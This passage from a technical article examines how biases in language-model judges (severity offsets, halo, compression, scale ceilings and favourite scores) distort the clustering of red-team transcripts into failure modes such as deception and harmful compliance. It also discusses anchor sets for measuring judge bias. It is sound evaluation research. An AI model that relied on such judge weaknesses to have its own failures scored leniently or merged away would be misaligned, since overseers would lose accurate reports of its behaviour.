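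The same bias can merge two failure modes if one of them occurs mainly in long transcripts. Suppose two modes are one point apart on each of ten dimensions and σ is 1, so their separation is √10, or 3.16. If the judge overrates every transcript of the lower-scoring mode by half a point on each dimension, the separation falls to 1.58 and the two peaks become one.

### Halo as shared noise

A judge's overall impression may be somewhat too harsh on one transcript and too lenient on the next, regardless of length or any other feature. All of a transcript's scores then share one error, drawn from a bell curve with variance τ². This error varies continuously, unlike the extra amount on long transcripts, so it doesn't create two groups by itself. It stretches every cluster along the direction in which all scores rise together.

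The covariance matrix within each cluster is

Σ = σ²I + τ²11ᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of p ones. The first term is the independent variation on each dimension and the second is the shared error. A standard result for inverting a matrix of this form gives

Σ⁻¹ = (1/σ²) × [I − τ²11ᵀ/(σ² + pτ²)]

Substituting this into the formula for D² gives

D² = [‖d‖² − τ²(1ᵀd)²/(σ² + pτ²)] / σ²

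Here ‖d‖² is the squared straight-line distance between the centres, and 1ᵀd is the sum of their differences over all dimensions. The subtracted term, which is the damage from halo, depends on that sum, so it is greatest when the two modes differ in the same direction on every dimension and zero when the differences cancel.

Take ten dimensions with σ and τ both equal to 1, and three pairs of failure modes whose centres are all 3.16 apart:

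| How the two modes differ | Separation without halo | Separation with halo |
|---|---|---|
| One point higher on all ten dimensions | 3.16 | 0.95 |
| 3.16 points higher on one dimension only | 3.16 | 3.01 |
| One point higher on five dimensions and one point lower on the other five | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The first pair merges into a single peak, and would even if τ were only 0.4. The other two pairs lose little or no separation. This kind of halo therefore mainly hides differences in level. A mild and a severe version of the same misbehaviour may merge, while deception and harmful compliance remain distinct.

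Scoring more dimensions still doesn't separate the first pair well. If the modes differ by c points on every dimension, D² is pc²/(σ² + pτ²), which approaches c²/τ² as p grows. With c and τ both equal to 1, the separation can't exceed 1 however many dimensions the judge scores.

Neuroscientists face the same question when they ask whether recording more neurons always makes two stimuli easier to tell apart, given that neurons share noise. Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, analysed recordings of roughly 17,600 to 21,500 neurons in the visual cortex of each of five mice. They concluded that the shared noise did not align closely enough with the difference between stimuli to limit the information, which kept growing with the number of neurons, though less than proportionally. The effect of a judge's shared error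 likewise depends on its direction as well as its size.

Shared noise can even look helpful. *Speed modulations in grid cell information geometry* gives an example with two neurons whose average responses are (1, 0) to one class of input and (0, 1) to another. If each neuron's noise has a variance of 1 and the correlation between them is ρ, then D² is 2/(1 − ρ). Raising ρ from 0 to 0.5 therefore raises the separation D from 1.41 to 2. Because the total variance is fixed, more shared noise means less independent noise, and only independent noise blurs a difference in shape. A halo added to the judge's other errors gives no such benefit because it leaves the independent noise unchanged.

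A method could achieve these separations if it allowed for the tilt of the clusters. A Gaussian mixture with full covariance matrices does, but k-means does not. K-means minimises the mean squared distance from points to their cluster centres. Splitting a bell-shaped cloud in half along a given direction reduces that distance by about 0.64 times the variance in that direction. Halo raises the variance along the level direction from σ² to σ² + pτ², which is 11 in this example, so splitting the transcripts into high scorers and low scorers gives a reduction of about 7. Splitting the third pair into its true failure modes gives a reduction of only about 2.65.

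K-means with two clusters would therefore return a "high" group and a "low" group, each containing an even mixture of the two failure modes. In this example, k-means switches to the wrong split once τ exceeds about 0.56σ, where the correlation between dimensions within a mode is about 0.24. That is close to the average error correlation of 0.26 in *LLM Judges as Raters*, though real variation between transcripts of the same mode would weaken the effect of the judge's errors.

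DBSCAN and HDBSCAN do not require round clusters, but they also use straight-line distance. Halo spreads neighbouring points apart along the level direction, so the gap between two modes stands out less from the ordinary spacing between points.

Each extra component of the full-covariance mixture adds 66 parameters in ten dimensions. In 38 dimensions it adds 780, far too many to estimate for a failure mode with 50 transcripts. Analysts often restrict the covariance matrices to save parameters, but the common diagonal restriction rules out the tilt that halo produces. A diagonal mixture may then cover one long, tilted cluster with several components in a row, splitting a single failure mode. Pankowska and Oberski mention a less drastic restriction that represents shared variation with a few common factors, and halo as described here needs only one.

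### Halo as compression towards the transcript's mean

An overall impression can also work by pulling a transcript's scores towards each other. A judge that finds a transcript "moderately bad" may give moderate scores on every dimension, including those on which the model behaved perfectly well. One way to write this is

observed scores = w × the transcript's mean + (1 − w) × true scores

where w is the weight of the overall impression. The level stays the same and the shape shrinks by a factor of 1 − w.

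A deceptive failure mode centred on (8, 2, 2) and a harmfully compliant one centred on (2, 8, 2) both have a mean of 4. With w at 0.8, their centres become (4.8, 3.6, 3.6) and (3.6, 4.8, 3.6), and the distance between them falls from 8.49 to 1.70. If the judge then adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the centres are less than 2 standard deviations apart, so the modes share a peak.

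The timing of the noise is crucial. If all the scatter were present before the compression, the compression would shrink it along with the difference between the centres, and the ratio would not change. Let s be the spread before compression and t the spread that enters afterwards. For two modes that differ only in shape,

D = (1 − w)‖d‖ / √[(1 − w)²s² + t²]

With s at 1 and t at 0, D is still 8.49. With t at 0.3 it falls to 4.7, and with t at 1 it falls to 1.66.

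In a real judge, some errors probably occur before the compression and others after it. If the judge misreads a message, the mistake may enter its overall impression and shrink with everything else. Random variation in which number the judge writes comes after the compression, so it does not shrink.

Rounding also comes last, because the judge has to give a whole number. At a weight of 0.8, the two centres round to (5, 4, 4) and (4, 5, 4), so they remain different. At a weight of 0.9, they become (4.4, 3.8, 3.8) and (3.8, 4.4, 3.8), which both round to (4, 4, 4), and no clustering method can separate transcripts with identical scores.

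K-means can go wrong even without late noise or rounding, because compression leaves differences in level at full size. Suppose transcript levels within each mode have a standard deviation of one point. Before compression, separating deception from harmful compliance reduces squared distance by about 18 units per transcript, while separating serious transcripts from mild ones reduces it by about 1.9. After compression at 0.8, the reduction from separating the modes drops to 0.7, while the reduction from separating by seriousness stays at 1.9. K-means then groups by seriousness, although the scores still contain the information about the two modes.

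The shared-noise form of halo therefore blurs differences in level, while the compression form shrinks differences in shape. A judge with both would tend to push k-means towards clusters that rank transcripts by how bad they are.

### Ceilings, whole numbers and favourite scores

A bounded scale limits how far a judge can move a score, though we have assumed no such limit so far. Because of this limit, a constant offset that would otherwise be harmless can merge two serious failure modes. If a judge adds two points to every score on a scale from 1 to 10, true scores of 8 and 10 both become 10, and the difference between them disappears.

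A ceiling on scores can also make a uniform bias change the shape of a transcript's profile. If the judge overrates each score in (9, 2, 2) by three points on a scale that stops at 10, the result is (10, 5, 5) instead of (12, 5, 5). The first score rises by only one point and the others by three, so the transcript looks less specifically deceptive than it is.

Skew creates a different problem, because it can make one failure mode look like two. Suppose the seriousness of one failure mode follows a bell curve with a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 1.5. If the judge rounds to whole numbers and caps scores at 10, about 37% of the transcripts score 10, 26% score 9, 21% score 8, and the rest score lower. A Gaussian mixture may fit a narrow component to the pile at 10 and a wider one to the rest. Ray and Lindsay note that the same single-peaked data may come from two normally distributed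 groups or from one group that isn't normally distributed. A better fit with two components can't show which is true.

Judges may also use some parts of the scale more readily than others. Schoonees, van de Velden and Groenen (2015), in *Constrained Dual Scaling for Detecting Response Styles in Categorical Data*, describe four such habits among questionnaire respondents: favouring high ratings, low ratings, the middle of the scale or its ends. They treat each habit as a curved relationship between what a person thinks and the number that person writes. They don't count a straight-line relationship as a response style. It shifts and rescales all ratings by fixed amounts, which preserves the relative positions of transcripts unless noise or rounding follows.

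A curved relationship between the true value and the judge's score stretches some parts of the scale and shrinks others. A judge that favours the middle moves severe and moderate cases closer together, while one that favours the ends can split a mode in the middle. In an extreme case, if a judge gives 3 to everything below 5.5 and 8 to everything above it, a failure mode centred on 5.5 becomes two equal groups five points apart. A milder bias can bend a cluster so that no single ellipse fits it. Pankowska and Oberski warn of this problem when errors depend on the true value.

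Heaping, or the repeated use of a few favourite numbers, affects density methods most directly. A judge that uses only 2, 5 and 8 can produce just 27 different score vectors on three dimensions, and any two of them are at least three points apart. With a radius below 3, DBSCAN can only group transcripts that have identical scores. In HDBSCAN, when enough transcripts share one vector, their core distances are zero, so they form an extremely dense group that survives almost every cut. The clusters then reflect the judge's favourite numbers. A Gaussian mixture component can also shrink onto a pile of identical points and gain a very high likelihood, unless the software limits how narrow the component can become.

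The five forms of bias compare as follows:

| Form of bias | Effect on clusters | Methods affected |
|---|---|---|
| Same offset on every transcript | None on straight-line distances; makes different profiles look alike under cosine | Cosine-based methods; any method after a fixed gate, at a scale ceiling or with pooled judges |
| Same error on all dimensions of some transcripts | Splits a mode that contains both affected and unaffected transcripts; can merge two modes if it affects mainly one | All methods that use the level of the scores |
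| Halo as shared noise | Merges modes that differ in level; stretches clusters but preserves differences in shape | Merging by level: all methods; errors from stretching: k-means, diagonal mixtures and, to a lesser degree, density methods |
| Halo as compression towards the transcript's mean | Merges modes that differ in shape when noise or rounding follows | All methods; k-means even without later noise if seriousness varies enough |
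| Ceilings, whole numbers and favourite scores | Merge modes that reach the ceiling; split modes at piles of common scores | Merging: all methods; false components: Gaussian mixtures; clusters of identical scores: DBSCAN and HDBSCAN |

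## Measuring the judge's bias before clustering

The effect of a judge's bias on the clusters depends on how large the bias is relative to the scatter in the scores, so a red team should measure its own judge's bias before clustering. It can do this with an anchor set, a fixed sample of transcripts that people have scored carefully. The team can compare the judge's scores with the human scores to estimate the judge's severity on each dimension, then its compression and halo. It can then check whether the judge's errors depend on features of the transcript, such as length, language or refusal style.

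### Building the anchor set

The anchor set should include transcripts that the gate rejected, because failures that a lenient judge misses end up there. For each suspected failure mode, it should also include long and short transcripts in every language used. If all the deceptive anchors are long, nobody can tell an error about deception from an error about length. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) reports a similar problem in five public datasets used for checking judges, where rules based only on surface features, such as length, reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels.

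Serious failures are rare in most campaigns, so a team may want to pick anchors partly by the judge's score. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) did this to choose 300 of 2,500 model responses for human scoring. This guarantees some high-scoring cases, but it makes the judge look better than it is, because the correlation between judge and human scores rises with the range of scores in the sample. If a judge's random error has a standard deviation of 1, its scores have a correlation of 0.71 with the true scores when the true scores also have a standard deviation of 1, and 0.89 when they have a standard deviation of 2.

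Picking anchors by score also biases the error estimates. The transcripts that the judge scored highest disproportionately include ones it overrated, so its average error among them is positive even if it has no offset overall. Weighting each anchor by the number of transcripts it represents corrects the overall average.

At least two people should score each anchor independently, without seeing the judge's scores. Several of the calculations below don't work with only one human score. For 100 anchors and ten dimensions, this means at least 2,000 human scores.

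### Severity

The judge's offset on a dimension is its score minus the human score, averaged over the anchors. If these differences have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the estimated offset has a standard error of 0.27 points with 30 anchors and 0.15 with 100.

The fullest audit of this kind is Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli's *LLM Judges as Raters*, the essay-scoring study mentioned earlier. Its 12 judges, from four providers, scored 2,377 essays three times each. The essays comprised 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam and 1,400 English essays. On the Portuguese essays, scored from 0 to 1000, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest 189 below, a spread of 219 points. On the English essays, the judges' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of the scale, depending on the essay set, while two trained human raters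 differed by about 1%. A range across 11 judges will be wider than a gap between two people, but the judges' standard deviation was still 8 to 15 times the human one.

As a share of the range, 219 points would be about two points on Petri's 1-to-10 scale. In the earlier example, an offset of 1.5 points was enough to lose a failure mode at the gate.

Correlation does not measure a judge's severity, because adding a constant to every score leaves the correlation unchanged. All 12 judges' scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, so a team choosing a judge by correlation would have seen little difference between them.

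Severity also changes when the provider updates the model. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models and found a shift in every pair. The largest was a drop of 133 points between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. Rescoring the same 20 essays with both versions was usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, while detecting the smallest took about 100. A red team that changes judge versions during a campaign should rescore its anchors before pooling the results.

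A team should estimate the judge's severity offset separately on each dimension of the rubric, because the offset can differ between dimensions. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine models answer ten questions about each social media comment in a set. The questions ranged from whether the comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. All nine models reported signs of hatefulness more readily than the median human rater did. But relative to their own overall tendency, they were generally less likely to report that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide.

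The prompt and the scale also affect a judge's bias. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested 120 combinations of ten models, four scales and three levels of prompt detail. On 521 sentences that people had rated for toxicity from 1 to 7, the judges' average score differed from the human average by a mean of only 0.16 points across combinations. But changing the scale alone could shift the average by up to 0.93 points. Most of this came from the −3 to 3 scale, on which judges scored toxicity 0.31 points too high on average, probably because they took zero to mean "neutral". Detailed instructions for each value on the scale reduced the problem.

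In a second task, the judges marked answers to exam questions as correct or incorrect. More detailed prompts barely changed their accuracy, but the share of errors in which a judge marked a wrong answer correct fell from 81.3% to 52.4%. The team should therefore score the anchors with the exact prompt and scale it will use for the campaign. These judges rated single sentences or checked answers against a key, so their errors could well be larger on long transcripts.

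Estimating the offset takes few anchors. In Sunkavalli's tests, the typical error (the root-mean-square difference from the human scores) was 191 points before any correction. Subtracting an offset reduced it to 167 when the offset was estimated from 10 anchor essays, 162 with 30, and 160 with 100. Correcting the scale as well, using a straight line, reduced it to 154. So 30 anchors gave nearly all the improvement possible from subtracting an offset, but most of the error remained because it differed from essay to essay.

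The error that remains after correction can still affect pass/fail decisions. With a pass mark of 600 points, one harsh judge's scores put 57% of the essays on the wrong side before correction and 26% after it.

Averaging repeated calls to the judge removes the variation between calls but leaves any error that the judge makes every time. Nine of the twelve judges met the study's threshold for reproducible scores with one call, and the other three needed two. But even the best judge was less accurate than a second trained human on three of the four sets of English essays.

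### Compression

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) examined the scores that Llama 3.1 70B gave for separate traits of student essays. The model's scores had smaller standard deviations than the human scores on nearly all traits, which suggests compression. For content quality, the model's average score was close to the human average, but its agreement with human raters was still low.

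Comparing standard deviations can miss compression, because random error also adds spread. Suppose the true scores have a standard deviation of 2. A judge with a scale of 0.6 shrinks this to 1.2, but random error with a standard deviation of 1.6 brings the standard deviation of the judge's scores back to 2, so the judge appears to use the full range.

Plotting the judge's scores against one person's and measuring the slope has the opposite fault. Random error in the human scores flattens the slope, so even a judge with no compression appears to have some. With two independent human raters, the team can avoid both problems:

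scale = covariance of judge and rater 1 / covariance of rater 1 and rater 2

If the raters' errors are unrelated to each other and to the judge's, they drop out of both covariances. In the example, the ratio is 2.4/4, or 0.6, which is correct. The slope against one rater whose random error has a standard deviation of 1 would be 2.4/5, or 0.48.

This problem arose in Sunkavalli's data. On the Portuguese essays, which had only one human score each, the judges averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth of essays and 216 below it for the strongest fifth. Some of this apparently severe compression must come from error in the human scores. The English essays had two raters, so Sunkavalli could group them by one rater's score and measure the judges against the other's. Compression was clear on two of the four sets, absent on one and reversed on another, so a team can't assume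 it knows whether its judge compresses the scale.

For clustering, it matters more whether the judge shrinks the differences between a transcript's own scores, such as by turning (9, 2, 3) into (7, 4, 4). To measure this, the team subtracts each transcript's mean from its scores and applies the same ratio to what remains, pooling over dimensions. A result of 0.4 would mean the judge preserves only 40% of the difference in shape between failure modes.

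### Why one judge's scores cannot reveal halo

The psychologist Edward Thorndike based his 1920 account of halo on the ratings that army officers gave their men. Scores for separate qualities, such as intelligence and physique, correlated more strongly than he thought plausible. He concluded that the officers formed a general opinion of each man and let it influence every rating. But good soldiers may really be good at many things. Psychologists later distinguished true halo, where the qualities do occur together, from illusory halo, which the rater adds.

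A red team has the same difficulty. If the judge's scale is 1 and its errors are unrelated to the true scores, then for any two dimensions

observed covariance = true covariance + variance of the shared error

Suppose a judge's deception and sycophancy scores each have a variance of 4, and their covariance is 2 (a correlation of 0.5). The model may often deceive and flatter in the same conversation, in which case all of the covariance comes from the model's behavior. Or the two failures may be unrelated, and the judge may score both higher whenever a transcript seems bad overall, which is a halo effect. Both explanations produce the same scores. More transcripts would give a more precise estimate of the total covariance but wouldn't separate the model's behavior from the judge's bias, and repeated calls to the judge would tend to reproduce the same halo effect.

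Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, explains why statistics based on one judge's output cannot reveal its systematic bias. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short science answers against ten-item checklists and got 4.72% of the verdicts wrong. KR-20, a common measure of how consistently the items in a test vary together, was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so it could not distinguish this judge from a perfect one. When a judge repeats an error across the items for one answer, KR-20 cannot separate that error from a real property of the answer.

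The solution is to compare scores from different sources. The covariances below are invented:

| Scores compared | Covariance | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A on deception, judge A on sycophancy | 2.0 | Real co-occurrence, errors common to both judges, judge A's own halo |
| Judge A on deception, judge B on sycophancy | 1.2 | Real co-occurrence, errors common to both judges |
| Human rater 1 on deception, human rater 2 on sycophancy | 0.7 | Real co-occurrence |

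Subtracting the second row from the first leaves 0.8 for judge A's own halo, and subtracting the third from the second leaves 0.5 for errors that both judges make. The remaining 0.7 is real. The two human scores in the last row should come from different people, because one person's scores would contain that person's halo. The calculation also assumes that the judges and raters all have a scale of 1 and that the human raters share no bias.

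Psychologists call this a multitrait-multimethod design. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) applies it to language model evaluation by treating an observed result as the sum of the trait, the method's bias and random error.

An experiment can also separate halo from real co-occurrence. A researcher edits a transcript so that the model tells a lie but is no more sycophantic than before, and has the judge score both versions. The deception score should rise, but a rise in the sycophancy score would be a halo effect.

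The first half of this test is as important as the second, because a judge that ignores a lie changes none of its scores and so passes a halo test. Chen and colleagues tested seven judges on edited claims about scientific evidence. Some edits changed only the wording, and others made a claim overreach its evidence. With thresholds set so that the judges kept their verdict after about 95% of the harmless edits, they changed it after only 32% of the edits that made a claim overreach.

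### How much halo judges show

Sunkavalli estimated halo with a many-facet Rasch model, which predicts each score from a few separate influences:

log(P_k / P_{k−1}) = essay quality − judge severity − difficulty of the trait − threshold_k

Here P_k is the probability that the judge gives score category k, and the threshold is how hard it is to move up to that category from the one below. The residual is the difference between the actual and predicted scores. If a judge's residuals on different traits of the same essay tend to be high or low together, the judge may have a halo effect. The average correlation of 0.264 mentioned earlier comes from the Portuguese essays.

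The first comparison with people seemed unfavourable to the judges, but the human figures came from English essays scored on different traits. Sunkavalli collected 7,700 more judge scores on two sets of English essays, using the same traits as the human raters, and fitted judges and humans in the same model. No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human on either set. On the first set, halo ranged from 0.07 to 0.36 for the judges and was 0.36 and 0.47 for the two humans. On the second, it ranged from 0.27 to 0.58 for the judges and was 0.53 and 0.59 for the humans.

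Sunkavalli treats this second comparison as the better estimate but regards the question as open, partly because the check followed an unfavourable first result. The same human raters also had much lower figures when the model contained only humans, which is another reason for caution. The joint model's estimate of each essay's quality probably depends mostly on the judges, who greatly outnumber the two humans. A person who disagrees with the judges about an essay as a whole will then have residuals in the same direction on every trait, which looks like halo. The check removes the evidence that judges are worse than people without showing that they are better.

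Another reason for a red team not to rely on this model is that it gives each essay a single overall quality, whereas a transcript can be very deceptive and not at all sycophantic. If two kinds of failure really occur together, some of that correlation will remain in the residuals and look like a halo effect. Subtracting human scores from the judge's scores on each dimension avoids this.

In a test with 125 Portuguese essays and six of the cheaper judges, scoring each dimension in a separate call reduced the median residual correlation from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. A red team using all 38 of Petri's dimensions would need 38 calls per transcript, so it could first try this on the anchor set to see whether the improvement justifies the cost.

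Halo on red-team transcripts could be stronger or weaker than on essays. Essay traits all concern writing quality, while deception and harmful compliance may have little to do with each other. Transcripts can also be far longer and contain tool output. Sunkavalli's judges were limited to 100-token replies, too short to reason in writing before scoring, whereas Petri's judge justifies its scores.

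In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) report much higher correlations on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers to 500 difficult questions with a baseline model's. Four judges scored the answers for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The rank correlations between most pairs of criteria were above 0.93. If every pair of criteria had a correlation of 0.93, a single direction would account for (1 + 4 × 0.93)/5, or 94%, of the variance in standardised scores. The score vectors would lie almost on a line, and clustering could do little except separate high scores from low ones.

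Correlations above 0.93 would be a problem for clustering whatever their cause, but they don't measure halo, because they are raw correlations and a good answer tends to be both correct and complete. In Sunkavalli's data, the judges' raw correlations between essay traits ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, far above the residual average of 0.264, and the human scores had a raw correlation of 0.64. Halo probably contributes to values above 0.93, but we can't say how much without human scores for the same answers.

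Feuer and colleagues also had judges score the criteria one at a time. The scores changed a lot but the ranking of the models did not, and the researchers concluded that scoring everything together had not caused the problems they found. This result is consistent with a real correlation between the criteria, but also with a bias that the judges repeat in each separate call.

In the same study, the scores on the five criteria often explained little of the judge's overall verdict. They left 26% of its variance unexplained for GPT-4o mini and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning. A team that selects failures by overall verdict may therefore be selecting them for reasons that the score vectors do not contain.

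### When judges agree with each other

A team without human scores might hope that agreement between several judges is good enough. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, tested this idea with 42 judges on questions and answers in Indian languages. In one of their two datasets, three people had independently rated each of 1,182 answers, so the researchers could compare five judges with individual humans:

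| Rubric | Two judges | Two humans | Judge and human | Judge–human as a share of human–human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% |

The middle three columns are average correlations. On the first two rubrics, which the researchers class as subjective, the judges agreed with each other about as much as people agreed with each other, but they agreed much less with people. Most of that gap closed on task quality, which had requirements a judge could verify. This is only one verifiable rubric, but it suggests that a judge may be more trustworthy when it can check a claim against a tool log than when it must decide whether a reply was manipulative.

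The judges also used less of the scale. Their standard deviations were 69% to 78% of the human ones in this dataset, and the median judge's was less than half the human one in the other dataset, which covered health advice. In the health dataset, capturing 95% of the variance in scores on four criteria took four independent directions for the human scores, but three or fewer for 11 of the 14 judges. With fewer directions, two failure modes can differ in fewer ways. But judges whose scores varied in more directions did not agree better with people, since the extra variation could reflect something people did not care about. Fine-tuning likewise widened the judges' scores to roughly the human spread but improved agreement only slightly.

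Adding more judges helps only up to a point. Suppose each judge's score contains some of what people value, something else that all the judges respond to, such as a fluent style, and an error of its own. Averaging cancels only the separate errors. If each judge has a correlation of r with the human reference and ρ with every other judge, the average of k judges has a correlation of

r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

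with the reference. As k grows, this approaches r/√ρ and not 1. The average converges on whatever the judges have in common, which Mukherjee and colleagues call their shared axis.

They measured this by comparing judges, and a held-out human, with the average of two other human raters. They report angles, whose cosines give these approximate correlations:

| Rubric | One judge | Two judges | Five judges | One human |
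|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.55 |

Two judges were enough to match a person on task quality, but five were not enough on the subjective rubrics. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that no number of such judges would be enough, but this goes beyond their measurements. They assume that each extra judge contributes about 0.6 times as much as the one before, whereas the formula above implies a slower decline. By that formula, eight to ten similar judges would match one person on hallucinations. The correlation would still not exceed about 0.49 however many judges were added, so the point about the shared axis still holds.

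Vaugrante and Hagendorff found a clearer benefit from averaging three judges, which reduced the deviation from human toxicity scores by 35%. The judges' offsets tended to be in different directions, so averaging partly cancelled them, but it does not cancel an error that all the judges make.

Averaging scores can even make a false cluster easier to find. Suppose long transcripts make up half of one failure mode, and every judge scores them half a point too high on all ten dimensions. On each dimension, real differences between transcripts have a variance of 0.5, and each judge's random error adds another 0.5, with all of these independent. With one judge, the separation between long and short transcripts is 0.5 × √10, or 1.58, which is too small to produce two peaks. Averaging five judges reduces the total variance from 1 to 0.6 and raises the separation to 2.04, just above the threshold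 for two peaks. Averaging repeated calls to one judge has the same effect.

### Errors that depend on the transcript

To look for subset shift, the team averages the judge's error over all dimensions of each anchor, then compares subsets, such as long and short transcripts or different languages. The team has to subtract the human scores from the judge's because long transcripts may contain worse behaviour, in which case the judge is right to give them higher scores.

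If the average errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, a comparison of 50 long and 50 short anchors will detect a true difference of 0.56 points about 80% of the time. With 20 long and 80 short anchors, the difference has to be 0.70 points to be detected as often. An earlier example with ten independent dimensions needed a shift of 0.95 points to split a failure mode, which either anchor set would probably detect. With 38 independent dimensions, a shift of about half a point can cause a split, and the team would need roughly 130 anchors to detect it.

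Testing many features creates false alarms. With ten independent tests at the usual 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significant by accident. One remedy is to shuffle the errors among the anchors thousands of times and record the largest difference on any feature each time. A real difference should exceed 95% of these recorded differences.

A subset shift also inflates the estimate of halo, because it moves all of a transcript's scores together. If half the transcripts receive an extra point on every dimension, that alone adds 0.25 to the covariance between the judge's errors on any two dimensions. The team should recalculate halo after subtracting the average error separately for transcripts inside and outside the subset. If the estimate falls sharply, the judge was mostly reacting to the feature that defines the subset, not to an overall impression.

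No published study appears to have measured halo on red-team transcripts against human scores, but safety data provide some evidence about severity and content-dependent errors. Sachdeva and Boudol come closest to measuring subset shift. Using 5,990 comments, they estimated how much each model's severity changed with the group a comment targeted, assuming the change was the same on all ten questions. Of 126 combinations of model and group, 82 showed a statistically significant change. All nine models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than their overall severity would predict, and most rated comments about gay people as less hateful than it would predict. With so many comments, even small shifts can be statistically significant, and the analysis did not test whether the shifts were the same across questions.

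In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six judges answer six yes-or-no questions about chatbot responses, including whether each response was safe. For requests involving violence and other overt harms, the judges agreed fairly well on safety, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.60 in English. For advice in regulated fields and automated decisions, alpha was −0.04. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of these responses unsafe, on the grounds that a chatbot should not give such advice, while the other judges accepted most of them. Haiku was therefore much stricter than the other judges, but only on this kind of transcript. Without human labels, the study cannot show which judge was right.

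The style of a response can also mislead a judge. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) found that judges reliably recognised refusals but overrated the harm in empty promises, such as offering a step-by-step guide but not giving one. A red team could therefore put these responses in its harmful compliance cluster by mistake. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's finding that apologetic wording could change judges' preferences about which response was safer by up to 98%.

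A team can test for such errors without human scores by changing only the feature in question. It can add harmless turns to a transcript, translate it or remove the apology from a refusal, then have the judge score both versions. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested translations and found that Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the Hindi version of one response unsafe because it lacked warnings, but rated the English original safe although it lacked them too. The team should check that the edit preserved the meaning, especially after machine translation. These tests can also find errors that the anchor set misses. If long transcripts make human raters and the judge harsher by the same amount, subtracting one set of scores from the other will hide the bias, but adding harmless turns will still raise the judge's scores.

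## Choosing between density-based and mixture-based clustering

Once a red team knows roughly how its judge errs, it can look for a clustering method that works despite those errors. Most of the evidence comes from simulations, in which researchers generate points from known groups, add errors and see which methods still find the groups. None of the simulations below used scores from a language-model judge, so applying their results to red teaming is an inference.

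Few researchers have studied how errors in data affect clustering. Pankowska and Oberski cite a 1980 study in which Milligan added outliers, random error and distortions of the scale to artificial data, then ran k-means and hierarchical methods. The errors often made the true clusters harder to recover. Milligan did not test systematic error, so Pankowska and Oberski set out to test it.

### Mixtures against DBSCAN

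One comparison of a Gaussian mixture model with DBSCAN used 1,000 points in three dimensions, drawn from three bell-shaped groups of 400, 350 and 250. On the error-free data, the mixture model put every point in the right group. DBSCAN got 964 right and labelled the other 36 as noise.

They then added errors to a random 10%, 20% or 40% of the points. The errors came in three sizes and affected either one variable or all three. The errors were either random, averaging zero, or systematic, pushing all the chosen points in the same direction with some scatter. A large systematic error on one variable, for example, added 10 units on average, with a standard deviation of 2. The researchers ran each of the 36 resulting conditions 100 times.

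For the mixture, they tried 1 to 10 components, chose the number by BIC, and recorded the result before and after merging overlapping components. The table gives the average ARI between each clustering and the same method's clustering of the error-free data:

| Error added | Mixture before merging | Mixture after merging | DBSCAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small random, all three variables, 20% of points | 0.817 | 0.984 | 0.623 |
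| Small systematic, all three variables, 20% of points | 0.685 | 0.991 | 0.656 |
| Medium systematic, all three variables, 20% of points | 0.517 | 0.848 | 0.233 |
| Large systematic, all three variables, 40% of points | 0.274 | 0.204 | 0.062 |
| Large random, one variable, 40% of points | 0.725 | 0.996 | 0.685 |
| Large systematic, one variable, 40% of points | 0.586 | 0.587 | 0.530 |

When 20% of the points had small systematic errors on all three variables, the mixture model averaged 6.3 components for three groups. Merging components reduced this to 3.0 and nearly restored the original clustering, while DBSCAN scored 0.656. When 40% of the points had large errors on all three variables, both methods failed.

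The last two rows of the table show that a small systematic error can do more harm than a larger random one. The large random error had a standard deviation of 16 units, more than the distance between any two group centres, yet the merged mixture recovered the groups almost perfectly. With a systematic error averaging only 10 units, the merged mixture scored 0.587. Systematic errors move a group's points to a new centre. Random errors scatter them widely around the same centre, so the extra component that describes the scattered points still overlaps with the original one.

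### What merging can and cannot undo

Component merging works in steps. The procedure measures the overlap between every pair of components, joins the pair that overlaps most, and measures again. It stops when no pair's overlap exceeds a chosen cut-off. Pankowska and Oberski used a measure based on the Bhattacharyya distance and a cut-off of 0.1. For two components with the same covariance matrix and a separation of D, the usual form of this measure is

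overlap = exp(−D²/8)

| Separation | Overlap | Merged at a cut-off of 0.1? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.32 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.14 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.04 | No |

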